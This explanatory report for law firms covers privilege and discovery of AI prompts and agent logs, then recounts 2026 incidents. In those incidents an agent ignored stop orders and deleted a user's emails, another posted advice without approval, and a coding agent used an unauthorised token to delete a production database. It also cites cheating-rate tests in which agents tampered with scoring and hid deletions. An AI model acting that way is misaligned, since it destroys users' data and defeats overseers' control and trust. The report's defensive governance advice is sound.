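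In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) likewise held in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* that sending information through a third party's system does not forfeit all privacy. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant acted independently of his lawyer, whereas a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. In New York, Justice Fischer (2026) followed that reasoning in *Assini v. Hayward* and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for another self-represented litigant's prompts, uploads and outputs.

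*Tate Group*, a Texas case, is closer to *Heppner* because the party had lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge read the ChatGPT conversations privately and ruled that a non-lawyer's preparation for litigation could qualify as work product under the Texas rule. But the judge ordered the plaintiff to disclose the discovery materials and work product it had shared with ChatGPT, as Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports.

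These are all trial-level decisions, and they protect work product. None holds that attorney-client privilege covers a conversation with a chatbot, so they conflict only with *Heppner*'s work-product ruling.

A firm's best authority is an older case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024). A California federal court there treated prompts that lawyers had written to test their legal theories as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) notes that another judge in the same district agreed in 2025.

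Protection is much weaker when AI helps to produce evidence. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents, but the district court stayed the order, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). On 2 December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that prompts used to choose an expert's documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. A firm whose agent selects documents for an expert should save every prompt from the start.

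### The English tribunal's warning

English law has two forms of privilege, according to Osborne Clarke, and both require confidentiality. Legal advice privilege covers communications between lawyer and client, and litigation privilege covers communications with third parties for the dominant purpose of a lawsuit.

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC), a case about false citations, a solicitor told the Upper Tribunal that he had used ChatGPT to improve draft emails to clients and summarise government decision letters. The three judges, Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026), said that pasting confidential material into ChatGPT puts it "on the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot free of these risks.

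The judges did not need to decide the privilege question, and their description of the technology is doubtful. They called ChatGPT "open source", but Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that it is a proprietary hosted service. Sending text to OpenAI is also different from publishing it. Goodwin's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains that many suppliers sell public and enterprise versions on different terms, so a product's name is not a reliable guide. English firms still have reason to heed the warning, since the judges said such conduct might justify referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

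### Applying the rulings to a firm's agent

None of these cases involved an agent working across a firm's systems, so their application to one is inference.

When the tenant's lawyer tells an agent to answer the landlord, she supplies the direction that was missing in *Heppner*. Her position is weaker if the agent has a standing instruction and starts work when an email arrives overnight. She could argue that the standing instruction covers each run, which would be easier if it named the matter and the legal purpose.

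A legal department may not be able to make the records of a business team's agent privileged simply by telling the team to run it. In 2025 a New York federal court refused privilege for a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts, supposedly made at the direction of in-house counsel, because it contained no legal advice.

The recent rulings on work product also help less with the warehouse lease than with a lawsuit. Negotiating a renewal is ordinary business, so the firm would probably have to rely on attorney-client privilege, which is easier to lose. Contract terms with suppliers therefore matter more for the lease than they would for a lawsuit.

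The order in *Morgan* sets out terms that firms can ask AI suppliers to accept. Before a party puts the other side's confidential documents into an AI tool, its contract must forbid the supplier to train on them. The contract must also forbid the supplier to share them, except with a company that needs them to deliver the service and accepts equivalent duties. It must require the supplier to delete the documents on request, and the party must keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell wrote the terms to protect confidential evidence, but they would also support a claim that privileged text stayed confidential. A supplier that insists on keeping prompts for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, may not satisfy the deletion requirement. A firm under a similar order should settle whether that retention is allowed before its agent opens the documents.

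Retrieved text may pass through several connected services, and the firm needs suitable terms with each company that receives it. If the agent copies a sentence of the lawyer's advice to the tenant into a public web search, that could waive privilege in the sentence under Rakoff's footnote. It would not waive work-product protection under Patti's reasoning, because the search company is not an adversary. The firm could say it never intended the disclosure, but it would have to explain why it gave the agent both the advice and the search tool.

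### What one run leaves behind

An agent's run leaves several kinds of record, often held by different companies, while a conversation with an assistant leaves mainly prompts and answers. The last column is inference from the rulings and assumes that the landlord has demanded the records in a lawsuit.

| Record | In the lease run | Could the firm withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer the landlord, and accept no more than a 6% rise | Probably, because they reveal the client's confidential position |
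| Retrieved passages | The signed lease, an early draft and the lawyer's advice | The advice, probably; the lease does not become privileged because an agent read it |
| Intermediate drafts | A version that concedes the roof repairs | Probably, if it stayed within confidential systems |
| Tool calls | Searches, document versions opened, the email sent | Uncertain |
| Approvals | The lawyer's name, the time, the text she saw and her comments | Her comments, probably; the name and time are harder to protect |
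| Memory | A note that the tenant would pay 6% more | Probably, unless the agent has used it for someone else |

It is uncertain whether records of an agent's tool calls are protected. A list of opened documents can show how a lawyer is building a case, and Dominguez Braswell cites a 1985 appeal decision, *Sporck v. Peil*, that protected a lawyer's selection of documents from among the thousands produced in a lawsuit. But if the agent made the selection, an opponent can argue that the list reveals nothing about the lawyer's thinking. The Texas order also weighs against protection, since a court that wants to know which documents went into an AI tool could find out from the agent's log.

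### Proving supervision without handing over strategy

Courts have begun to examine how lawyers supervise AI. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) describes *Cork v Smith*, in which the English High Court criticised a firm and two supervising solicitors over a junior associate's use of the firm's AI tool for drafting. Supervisors who check such work need evidence that they did so.

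If the tenant sues the firm over the agent's wrong deadline, the firm normally can't withhold the log from the tenant as privileged, because the privilege belongs to the tenant. The log helps the firm if it shows that the lawyer opened the signed lease before she approved the date, but hurts the firm if it shows that she approved the date four seconds after the request appeared.

In a dispute with the landlord, the firm would want to withhold the log on the tenant's behalf, but it might also want to use part of it, for instance to show that nobody authorised an offer. Disclosing that part could lead a court to order the firm to produce the whole log. According to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a New York court ordered production of a full ChatGPT transcript in 2025 because counsel had disclosed part of it.

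In *Concord v. Anthropic*, also described by Kilpatrick, music publishers planned to have witnesses testify about an investigation that used AI. The court held in December 2025 that the planned testimony waived protection for the prompts and outputs created after the lawsuit began. It did not order production of the earlier ones, because Anthropic could cross-examine the witnesses effectively using the investigation's statistics.

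That distinction suggests keeping two records. A ledger would hold the facts of the run: who started it, which document versions the agent opened, what it changed or sent, and who approved each action and when. A separate, restricted file would hold the instructions, drafts and comments. The firm could then offer the ledger as evidence of supervision and resist producing the restricted file. The ledger should identify documents by number instead of title, since titles can reveal confidential facts.

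The ledger could also record whether the lawyer opened the signed lease from the approval screen, as evidence that the approval involved real review. A court might still order more, but keeping no logs would be worse, because the firm would lose its proof of supervision while the supplier and the document system might still hold records that an opponent could use.

### Retention, litigation holds and deletion

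American courts apply their ordinary rules on electronic evidence to AI records, and Kilpatrick reports that none has created a special standard for preserving them. The duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone files a claim. The party must then impose a litigation hold, an instruction that suspends normal deletion. Kilpatrick advises that the hold cover prompts, outputs, logs and metadata, wherever they are stored. A firm that uses an agent should also preserve the agent's memory and approval records.

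A litigation hold can fail, as one did at The New York Times. During the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, its in-house counsel ordered a hold on logs from an internal AI tool. The employee responsible believed the system kept them for a year, but it deleted them after 90 days. The newspaper escaped consequences because the court found the lost logs irrelevant. A firm can't count on the same outcome if the missing log shows who approved a disputed email. It should check each supplier's actual deletion setting, and export the records if the supplier can't suspend deletion.

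Before a hold applies, a firm has more freedom to delete transcripts, subject to its duties to keep client files. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, is not legal authority, but it argues sensibly for a short, consistently enforced retention schedule, so that deletions don't look like a response to a looming lawsuit. Its suggested minimum of 12 months for records of tool calls is too short for a law firm, since a client in England normally has six years to sue for negligence.

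A retention rule for the lease run might look like this.

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Final reply, calendar entry and ledger | As long as the matter file |
| Instructions, approval text and comments | As long as the matter file, with restricted access |
| Retrieved passages and intermediate drafts | 90 days, if the document system keeps the versions the agent read |
| Agent memory | Until the matter closes, and never for use on another client's work |
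| Any of these under a litigation hold | Until the responsible lawyer lifts the hold |

The 90-day retention period is a compromise between keeping records to investigate mistakes and accumulating material for opponents. Suppose the run takes place on 1 November 2026 and the landlord writes on 4 January 2027 that the option has lapsed. A claim against the firm is now foreseeable, so the firm must impose a litigation hold at once. The drafts and retrieved passages are still 26 days from deletion. Under a 30-day rule, the firm would have deleted them on 1 December, which would have been legitimate but might have hurt the firm.

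Clients may ask a firm to delete what its agent kept. None of these rulings decides whether the firm must agree, and the deletion term in *Morgan* concerns an opponent's confidential documents. If the tenant asked on 5 January, the firm would have to keep anything under the hold. UK and EU data protection law gives individuals a right to erasure, except for information needed for legal claims. Without a hold, the firm could delete the working copies early, clear the agent's memory and ask each supplier to confirm deletion, while keeping the ledger and final documents for its own defence. The firm should explain in its engagement letter what it will delete on request and what it will keep.

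## Agents that exceeded their instructions: incidents of 2026

In three incidents between February and April 2026, agents deleted data or published advice without anyone telling them to, and no outsider had tampered with what they read. None of the three happened at a law firm, and as of early December there is no well-documented case at one. However, a firm has little reason to publicise such a mistake, and its duty of confidentiality might forbid it.

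### An inbox of emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. For weeks she had used an OpenClaw agent to sort a small test inbox. In February she gave it access to her real inbox, with an instruction that Willison (2026) reproduced from her posts: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

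The agent ran on a Mac mini and could search Yue's mail and move messages to the trash. It began clearing the inbox without showing her a plan. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", covered everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

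Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200, while Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the entire inbox. The agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived "hundreds", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. TechCrunch could not independently verify any of this, according to *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), Powered by AI's copy of its report. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so Yue could probably have restored them, but the published accounts don't report whether she did.

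The cause is also uncertain. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses the older parts of a long session into a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but in posts quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

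### Advice posted without approval

The second incident, in March, also involved Meta, this time on its internal systems. According to The Information, which saw the company's incident report, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed its advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data without permission, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It reported no sign that anyone had exploited the access, but has not explained how staff closed it.

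Meta played down the agent's part. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement that Futurism quotes, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that a footer identified it as a bot. But the engineer had asked for an analysis, and the agent acted by publishing one to other staff.

ComplexDiscovery instead reports that the content of the post itself opened access to the data. The account in which a person made the change is more likely because it agrees with Meta's statement, but Meta hasn't published enough detail to confirm this. An employee also told The Information that other security problems made the incident worse, so bad advice may not have been the only cause.

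### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data those companies depended on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, is the fullest account.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete live data. The deletion took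 nine seconds and Railway's system required no confirmation, so nobody had a chance to intervene.

The ordinary backups disappeared with the volume, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

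Railway's account differs from Crane's in two respects. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already offered narrower tokens, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), described the recovery as apparently complete and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

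Crane's headline refers to a confession because the agent, when asked for an explanation, listed the rules it said it had broken. That account is no more reliable than the reply Yue received. The main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a program for tracking versions of code). Deleting a database volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule as written may not have covered the deletion.

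### How often agents break rules in tests

AI companies have had more serious incidents in their own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during security tests. PBS reported that two of the organisations had not noticed.

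Single incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, offers some evidence. One of its tests measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

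The rates below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of TechCrunch's report.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
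| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

As with prompt injection, a firm can't judge this risk from how well a model does legal work. On Vals AI's version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, Grok 4.7 passed twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 5.5, but in Gray Swan's test it cheated about twelve times as often.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will break a rule in a law office, because they depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose. Cheating is also only one way an agent can exceed its instructions. If Yue is right that compaction made her agent lose the rule, a model with a low cheating rate could lose a rule the same way.

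*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, about half of them from public documents. METR found that 25 of the 44 also involved some deception by the agent. No agent disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is a good reason for a firm to have someone read its agents' logs. But the catalogue cannot include cases that nobody noticed, and METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents.

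### The same acts in a law firm

If Yue had been a litigator, some of the emails might have been evidence that her firm had to preserve. Under the US federal rules, a court can act when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, provided nobody can restore or replace it. The harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume the lost emails were unfavourable, require intent to deprive the other side of them, which an agent's mistake would rarely show. But a firm that let an agent delete messages from a mailbox under a litigation hold would struggle to argue it had taken reasonable steps.

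At a law firm, an incident like Meta's would be a breach of confidence. Suppose a lawyer acting for Linden, one of the two bidders for the packaging manufacturer, asks an agent to help with a colleague's general question about valuing factories. The agent posts its answer on the firm's internal forum and uses Linden's £212 million as an example. Marlow's team can read it within seconds, and those who do will still know the number after the post is deleted. Messages sent outside the firm would be worse. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that an OpenClaw agent with access to an engineer's iMessage account sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. Even a harmless message from a lawyer's account could reveal to a stranger who her clients are.

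PocketOS recovered its data, but a law firm could recover every record and still lose a client's case or contract. Suppose an agent wipes the firm's calendar on 30 December 2026 and the supplier restores it in full on 1 January. A client that rents a warehouse had until the end of December to renew its lease. If nobody remembered the deadline while the calendar was missing, the client has lost its option to renew.

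### Limits that hold when the model fails

Yue's instruction was clear, and she had tested the agent for weeks. The instruction failed because nothing but the model's compliance could stop the agent from deleting. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing", which is equally true of an instruction typed into a chat. Yue had asked the agent to suggest deletions, which required only read access. With only that access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it lost the instruction.

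Her testing also missed the condition that mattered, a full context, because the test inbox was too small. A firm that tries an agent on a dummy matter with thirty documents won't learn how it behaves in a lawsuit with thirty thousand. The dummy matter should be as large as the firm's biggest real one.

Limits enforced by software can also fail. Cursor has a mode that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Firms need to test these limits too, preferably by asking the agent to do something forbidden and checking that the system blocks it.

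The PocketOS agent used a credential nobody had given it, so its reach depended on every credential it could find. Law firms have the same weakness in their matter files, where it is less obvious. Lawyers email each other passwords for data rooms, client portals and court filing systems, then save those emails to the matter. Even an agent with read-only access to documents can read the passwords, and if it can also run code or use a web browser, it may be able to log in. Firms should keep passwords out of matter files and change any already saved there. They should also prefer access that expires quickly and covers one project, which Railway now offers to agents through its MCP server.

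If the agent at Meta only gave advice, narrow credentials would not have prevented the incident, because the agent reached the data through a colleague who had the access it lacked. Similarly, an agent in a law firm might tell a paralegal to move a folder in iManage, which can change who is able to read the documents inside. Staff should check an agent's advice before they change permissions or delete or send anything. Labeling the author as a bot is evidently not enough to make them do so.

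Yue's messages failed to stop her agent, but ending the process on the machine worked. A firm needs a way to stop an agent without relying on the model to read and obey a message. It should be able to cut off the agent's access at the document and mail systems, from a phone, at any hour. Stopping an agent can leave work half done, for example with forty documents moved and sixty still in place, so the log has to list each change in enough detail for someone to reverse it.

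A stop button is useless for an action that takes nine seconds. Before the incident, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it carried out deletions requested by software immediately. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. A law firm can similarly delay several of the actions in the lease example.

| Agent's action | How the firm could make it reversible | What it still couldn't undo |
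|---|---|---|
| Deletes a document or email | A recycle bin that the agent can't empty, and backups its credentials don't reach | Work that depended on the document while it was missing |
| Overwrites a draft | Automatic saving of earlier versions | Decisions someone made from the wrong draft |
| Files a document to the wrong matter | A record of its old location and permissions | What people read before staff moved it back |
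| Changes a deadline | A second calendar that the agent can't edit | A deadline that has already passed |
| Sends an email | A delay before it leaves the firm | Anything the recipient has read |

The delay should be long enough for someone to notice. Two minutes would help a lawyer who is watching the agent, but not one who left it running overnight. For overnight runs, the firm could hold every outgoing message until morning.

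### When an agent goes wrong

Anyone who sees an agent doing something unexpected should be able to cut off its access without asking permission. Yue spent at least three minutes sending messages while her agent emptied the inbox, and a junior employee who had to find a partner first would take far longer. One named person, such as the firm's general counsel, should decide when to declare an incident, with a deputy for nights and weekends. That person should declare one whenever an agent has opened, changed or sent something outside its task and nobody yet knows how much. With a false alarm, the firm would lose an hour or two of the agent's work.

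To stop an agent, the firm should first revoke its tokens for the systems it is changing. If the agent acts under a lawyer's identity, revoking its token is better than suspending her account, because she may need to email the client or check a deadline. The firm should next stop the agent's scheduled runs and any other agents it has passed work to, which could otherwise continue without it. The firm should then replace every password the agent could have read.

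Before anyone asks the agent to explain itself or repair the damage, the firm should copy the agent's instructions, memory, any compaction summaries, approvals and logs. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a new rule into its memory, changing a file that an investigator would have wanted to see unaltered. Abdelwahab also warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it. The firm should also suspend the automatic emptying of recycle bins, since the deleted items may be the only copies left.

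While one group preserves the records, the partner responsible for each affected matter should check its deadlines for the next two weeks against the original documents. Someone should also call the supplier. Crane waited more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery that took half an hour once the right person was involved. The contract should include an emergency contact and a promised recovery time before the firm connects the agent.

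In the United States, the main guidance on telling clients about a breach is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 483, from 2018. It concerns data breaches and cyberattacks, but its definition of a breach includes events that destroy important client information or seriously impair a lawyer's ability to work. An agent's mistake could fit that definition even without a hacker. Lawyers must act promptly to stop the breach and find out what happened. If the breach involved, or probably involved, a current client's material confidential information, they must tell the client enough to decide what to do next. The opinion sets no deadline in hours and finds no duty under the model rules to notify former clients, although privacy law or a contract may require it.

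A missed deadline fits better under Formal Opinion 481, from the same year, which requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or serious enough that the client might reasonably consider changing lawyers. Neither opinion mentions agents, but the table applies both to them.

| What happened | Whom to tell |
|---|---|
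| The agent trashed 200 emails and staff restored them all within an hour | Probably nobody outside the firm, if no work suffered |
| Some of the emails were evidence and are gone for good | The client at once, then probably the court and the other side |
| Marlow's team could read Linden's valuation | Linden; Marlow only as far as the firm can without revealing more about Linden |
| The landlord's lawyer received the tenant's internal notes | The landlord's lawyer immediately, with a request to delete them unread, and the tenant the same day |
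| The tenant missed its renewal date | The tenant at once, with advice to consider consulting another lawyer |

The firm may have to give notice before it understands what happened. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Clients may have even less time to protect themselves. If the agent attached notes that showed the landlord the highest rent the tenant would pay, the tenant needs to know before the next negotiating call, even if the firm can't yet explain why the agent attached them.

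## What a firm's governance programme has to cover

A firm can cut off a misbehaving agent quickly only if someone already knows what the agent can access and who is responsible for it. Goodman, in *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance to protect themselves*, cites research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only about one in five organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Firms can start from published governance programmes, though each author has a stake in the subject.

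### Three published programmes

Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends extending a company's existing AI programme. The extended programme includes a governance team, data rules, a legal review, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and written records of all of these. *Why Agentic AI Is a Core Enterprise and Governance Risk* addresses law firms directly and is published by Lockton, a broker that arranges solicitors' professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client claims for bad work. The longest of the three guides is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. Now in version 1.5, it combines advice with case studies from companies. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore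 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

All three call for access limited to what the task needs, human approval for the riskiest actions, logs, clear responsibilities, checks on suppliers, and training. Mayer Brown and IMDA divide responsibility among the same four groups and share several examples, including a deleted "production codebase", so one probably drew on the other and their agreement counts for less. Still, the 2026 incidents support the shared advice, because in two of the three incidents an agent had more access than its task required.

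| Programme | The author's interest | What only this programme asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer Brown | Sells legal advice on AI; the article also promotes its author's book on AI governance | A check of which AI statutes apply to the agent's task |
| Lockton | Arranges solicitors' insurance, so it benefits from fewer claims and from demand for cover | Rules for AI note-takers that join calls and meetings |
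| IMDA | Belongs to a government that wants companies to adopt AI as well as control it | A central catalogue of agent identities, and a fresh review when a model or tool changes |

Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI) launched the first version in January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is open about the aim, describing guardrails that leave "space for innovation". Several of the case studies also come from companies describing agents that they sell.

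A firm could easily overlook Lockton's rules on note-takers because it may not think of a meeting tool as an agent. If a note-taker joins a call between the tenant and its lawyer, it can create a permanent, searchable transcript of advice that nobody would otherwise have written down. Lockton recommends turning these tools off by default for sensitive meetings and giving organisers a way to remove one that a client or opponent brings.

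Each of the three programmes also has gaps. Lockton does not ask for a way to stop an agent. Mayer Brown suggests barring agents from sensitive databases, which in a law firm would rule out most client files. None explains how to keep two clients' information apart when one agent works for both. A firm has to add this safeguard itself, either with a separate agent for each team or with a rule that takes account of what the agent has already read.

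### Grading what an agent may do

Applying the same control to every action would either slow down harmless work or let dangerous work through. IMDA suggests judging an agent partly by whether it can change data or only read it, whether its changes are reversible, and how sensitive the data is. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos applied similar tests to IT support requests. Its agent handles the 60% of requests that are minor and reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

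National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, grades legal tasks green, yellow or red. It puts basic scheduling in green, where agents can run freely. That is sensible for a lunch meeting but not for a tenant's deadline to renew its lease. A firm would do better to grade each action by its consequences.

| Grade | Example | Control | Reason |
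|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Opening the signed lease | No approval, but software confines the agent to the permitted matter | Reading changes nothing, but text from the wrong file can end up in later work |
| 2. Drafting | Writing a reply to the landlord | A lawyer reviews the draft before anyone relies on it | A mistake has no effect while the draft is unused |
| 3. Changing internal records | Filing the reply, entering a date | Approval if colleagues will rely on the record without checking it; otherwise a log and a regular sample | Staff can reverse the change, but perhaps not before someone acts on it |
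| 4. Sending outside the firm | Emailing the landlord's lawyer | A lawyer releases each message | The firm can send a correction but can't make the recipient forget what she read |
| 5. Irreversible acts | Accepting the rent, serving a claim, paying money, deleting a file for good | The agent has no tool for it, so a person does it | A correction may not restore the client's position |

Lockton would require human authorisation before an agent binds the firm, submits a filing, gives legal advice, transfers funds or contacts anyone outside the firm. The table is stricter about binding the firm, filing and payments, because a hurried lawyer can approve the wrong request and software can skip an approval step. An agent with no payment tool can't pay anyone unless it finds another route, such as a password left in a file.

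Some actions belong in a higher grade than their names suggest. A web search belongs in grade 4, although it looks like reading, because a query such as "warehouse tenant willing to pay 6% more" sends the client's position to another company. Changes to permissions belong in grade 5. Dayos lets its agent handle access requests because it considers them fully reversible. But if a law firm's agent gives a member of Marlow's team access to Linden's folder, the firm can revoke that access with one click and she may already have read the valuation.

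### A register for three agents

A firm that runs one agent for legal research, one for contract review and one for client intake might keep a register like this.

| Entry | Research agent | Contract review agent | Client intake agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The lawyer in charge of research and precedents | The head of the property team | The partner responsible for new clients |
| Systems reached | Legal databases and approved precedents | The document system, for one named matter per task | The website chat, and a conflict check that returns only "match" or "no match" |
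| Permitted actions | Searching without client facts, reading and drafting memos | Reading, drafting, and proposing calendar entries | Asking set questions, recording the answers, and drafting a reply |
| Approval step | A lawyer releases any search that contains client facts and reviews each memo | A lawyer checks each deadline against the signed contract and sends all emails herself | A lawyer approves the set questions in advance and releases every other message |
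| Log | Searches, sources opened and drafts | Document versions opened, clauses cited, proposed dates and approvals | The conversation, the result of the conflict check, and who released each message |
| Way to stop it | The duty IT officer cancels its database login | Anyone on the team can revoke its access to the document system | Reception can replace the chat with a telephone number |

Each agent's owner should be a lawyer who understands the work, because an IT manager can't judge whether an agent should be reviewing leases at all. In IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, an accounting firm, a "use case owner" is accountable for whether an agent suits the task, while a technical team maintains the agent and watches for model changes. The law firm would need to divide responsibility the same way, with a deputy for each owner. Each agent should also have its own login.

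The contract review agent's reading access is the most dangerous because the agent can open an early draft instead of the signed lease. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, had a similar problem with an agent that answered security questionnaires from old versions of company documents. The company labelled each document with details such as its version and expiry date, and used software to select the current ones before the agent used them. A property team could label signed leases and amendments in the same way. Labelling older files would take staff time, but it would prevent the agent from taking a renewal date from the wrong document, whereas the approval step only gives someone a chance to catch the error.

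The intake agent is an exception to the rule that a lawyer releases every outgoing message, because a website chat would be useless if each question had to wait for a lawyer. The firm can keep the exception narrow by having a lawyer approve the wording of the agent's questions beforehand, along with a clear statement that the visitor is talking to AI. The agent can then choose among the approved questions, but it can't write and send an engagement letter, and it has no access to client files. Stability Solutions, which runs 26 internal agents, took a similar approach with its first public one. It gave that agent a separate, selected set of data and had staff screen visitors' messages before they reached the agent.

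It would also be useful to record the name of the person who can change the agent, because a colleague who edits its instructions changes the work of everyone who relies on it. Harvey's *Four Questions to Evaluate Your Firm's Agent Governance* (2026) recommends deciding who may create, modify and publish agents, much as a firm decides who may approve new software. Another useful entry is the event that triggers the next review, such as a new model, a new tool or a near miss. A review date alone isn't enough, because a supplier may replace the model the day after a review.

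The register should also include agents built into software the firm already uses. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD restricts those agents by default to the product they came with. A law firm that did the same could let a billing program's agent sort invoices without letting it read the document system.

### How many firms have such arrangements

The October 2026 survey of law firms and in-house teams asked about AI in general, not agents specifically. LexisNexis polled 543 lawyers in July about who managed AI governance. *Law firms and in-house teams face "AI governance gap"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that 38% named the IT team, 34% risk and compliance and 31% executive leadership, with some naming more than one. Another 18% said there was "no clear owner". These figures don't establish the article's conclusion that most firms and departments have yet to get on top of governance, because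 they count lawyers rather than firms, and a lawyer who can't name an owner may work at a firm that has one. Still, having an owner is of little help when an agent starts deleting emails if the lawyers don't know who the owner is.

In a newer American survey, which Best Law Firms published on 5 November, 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers had clear policies on using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). Such a policy may deal only with checking text. An earlier survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, from autumn 2025, found that most firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme (LawSites, 2026, *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year*).

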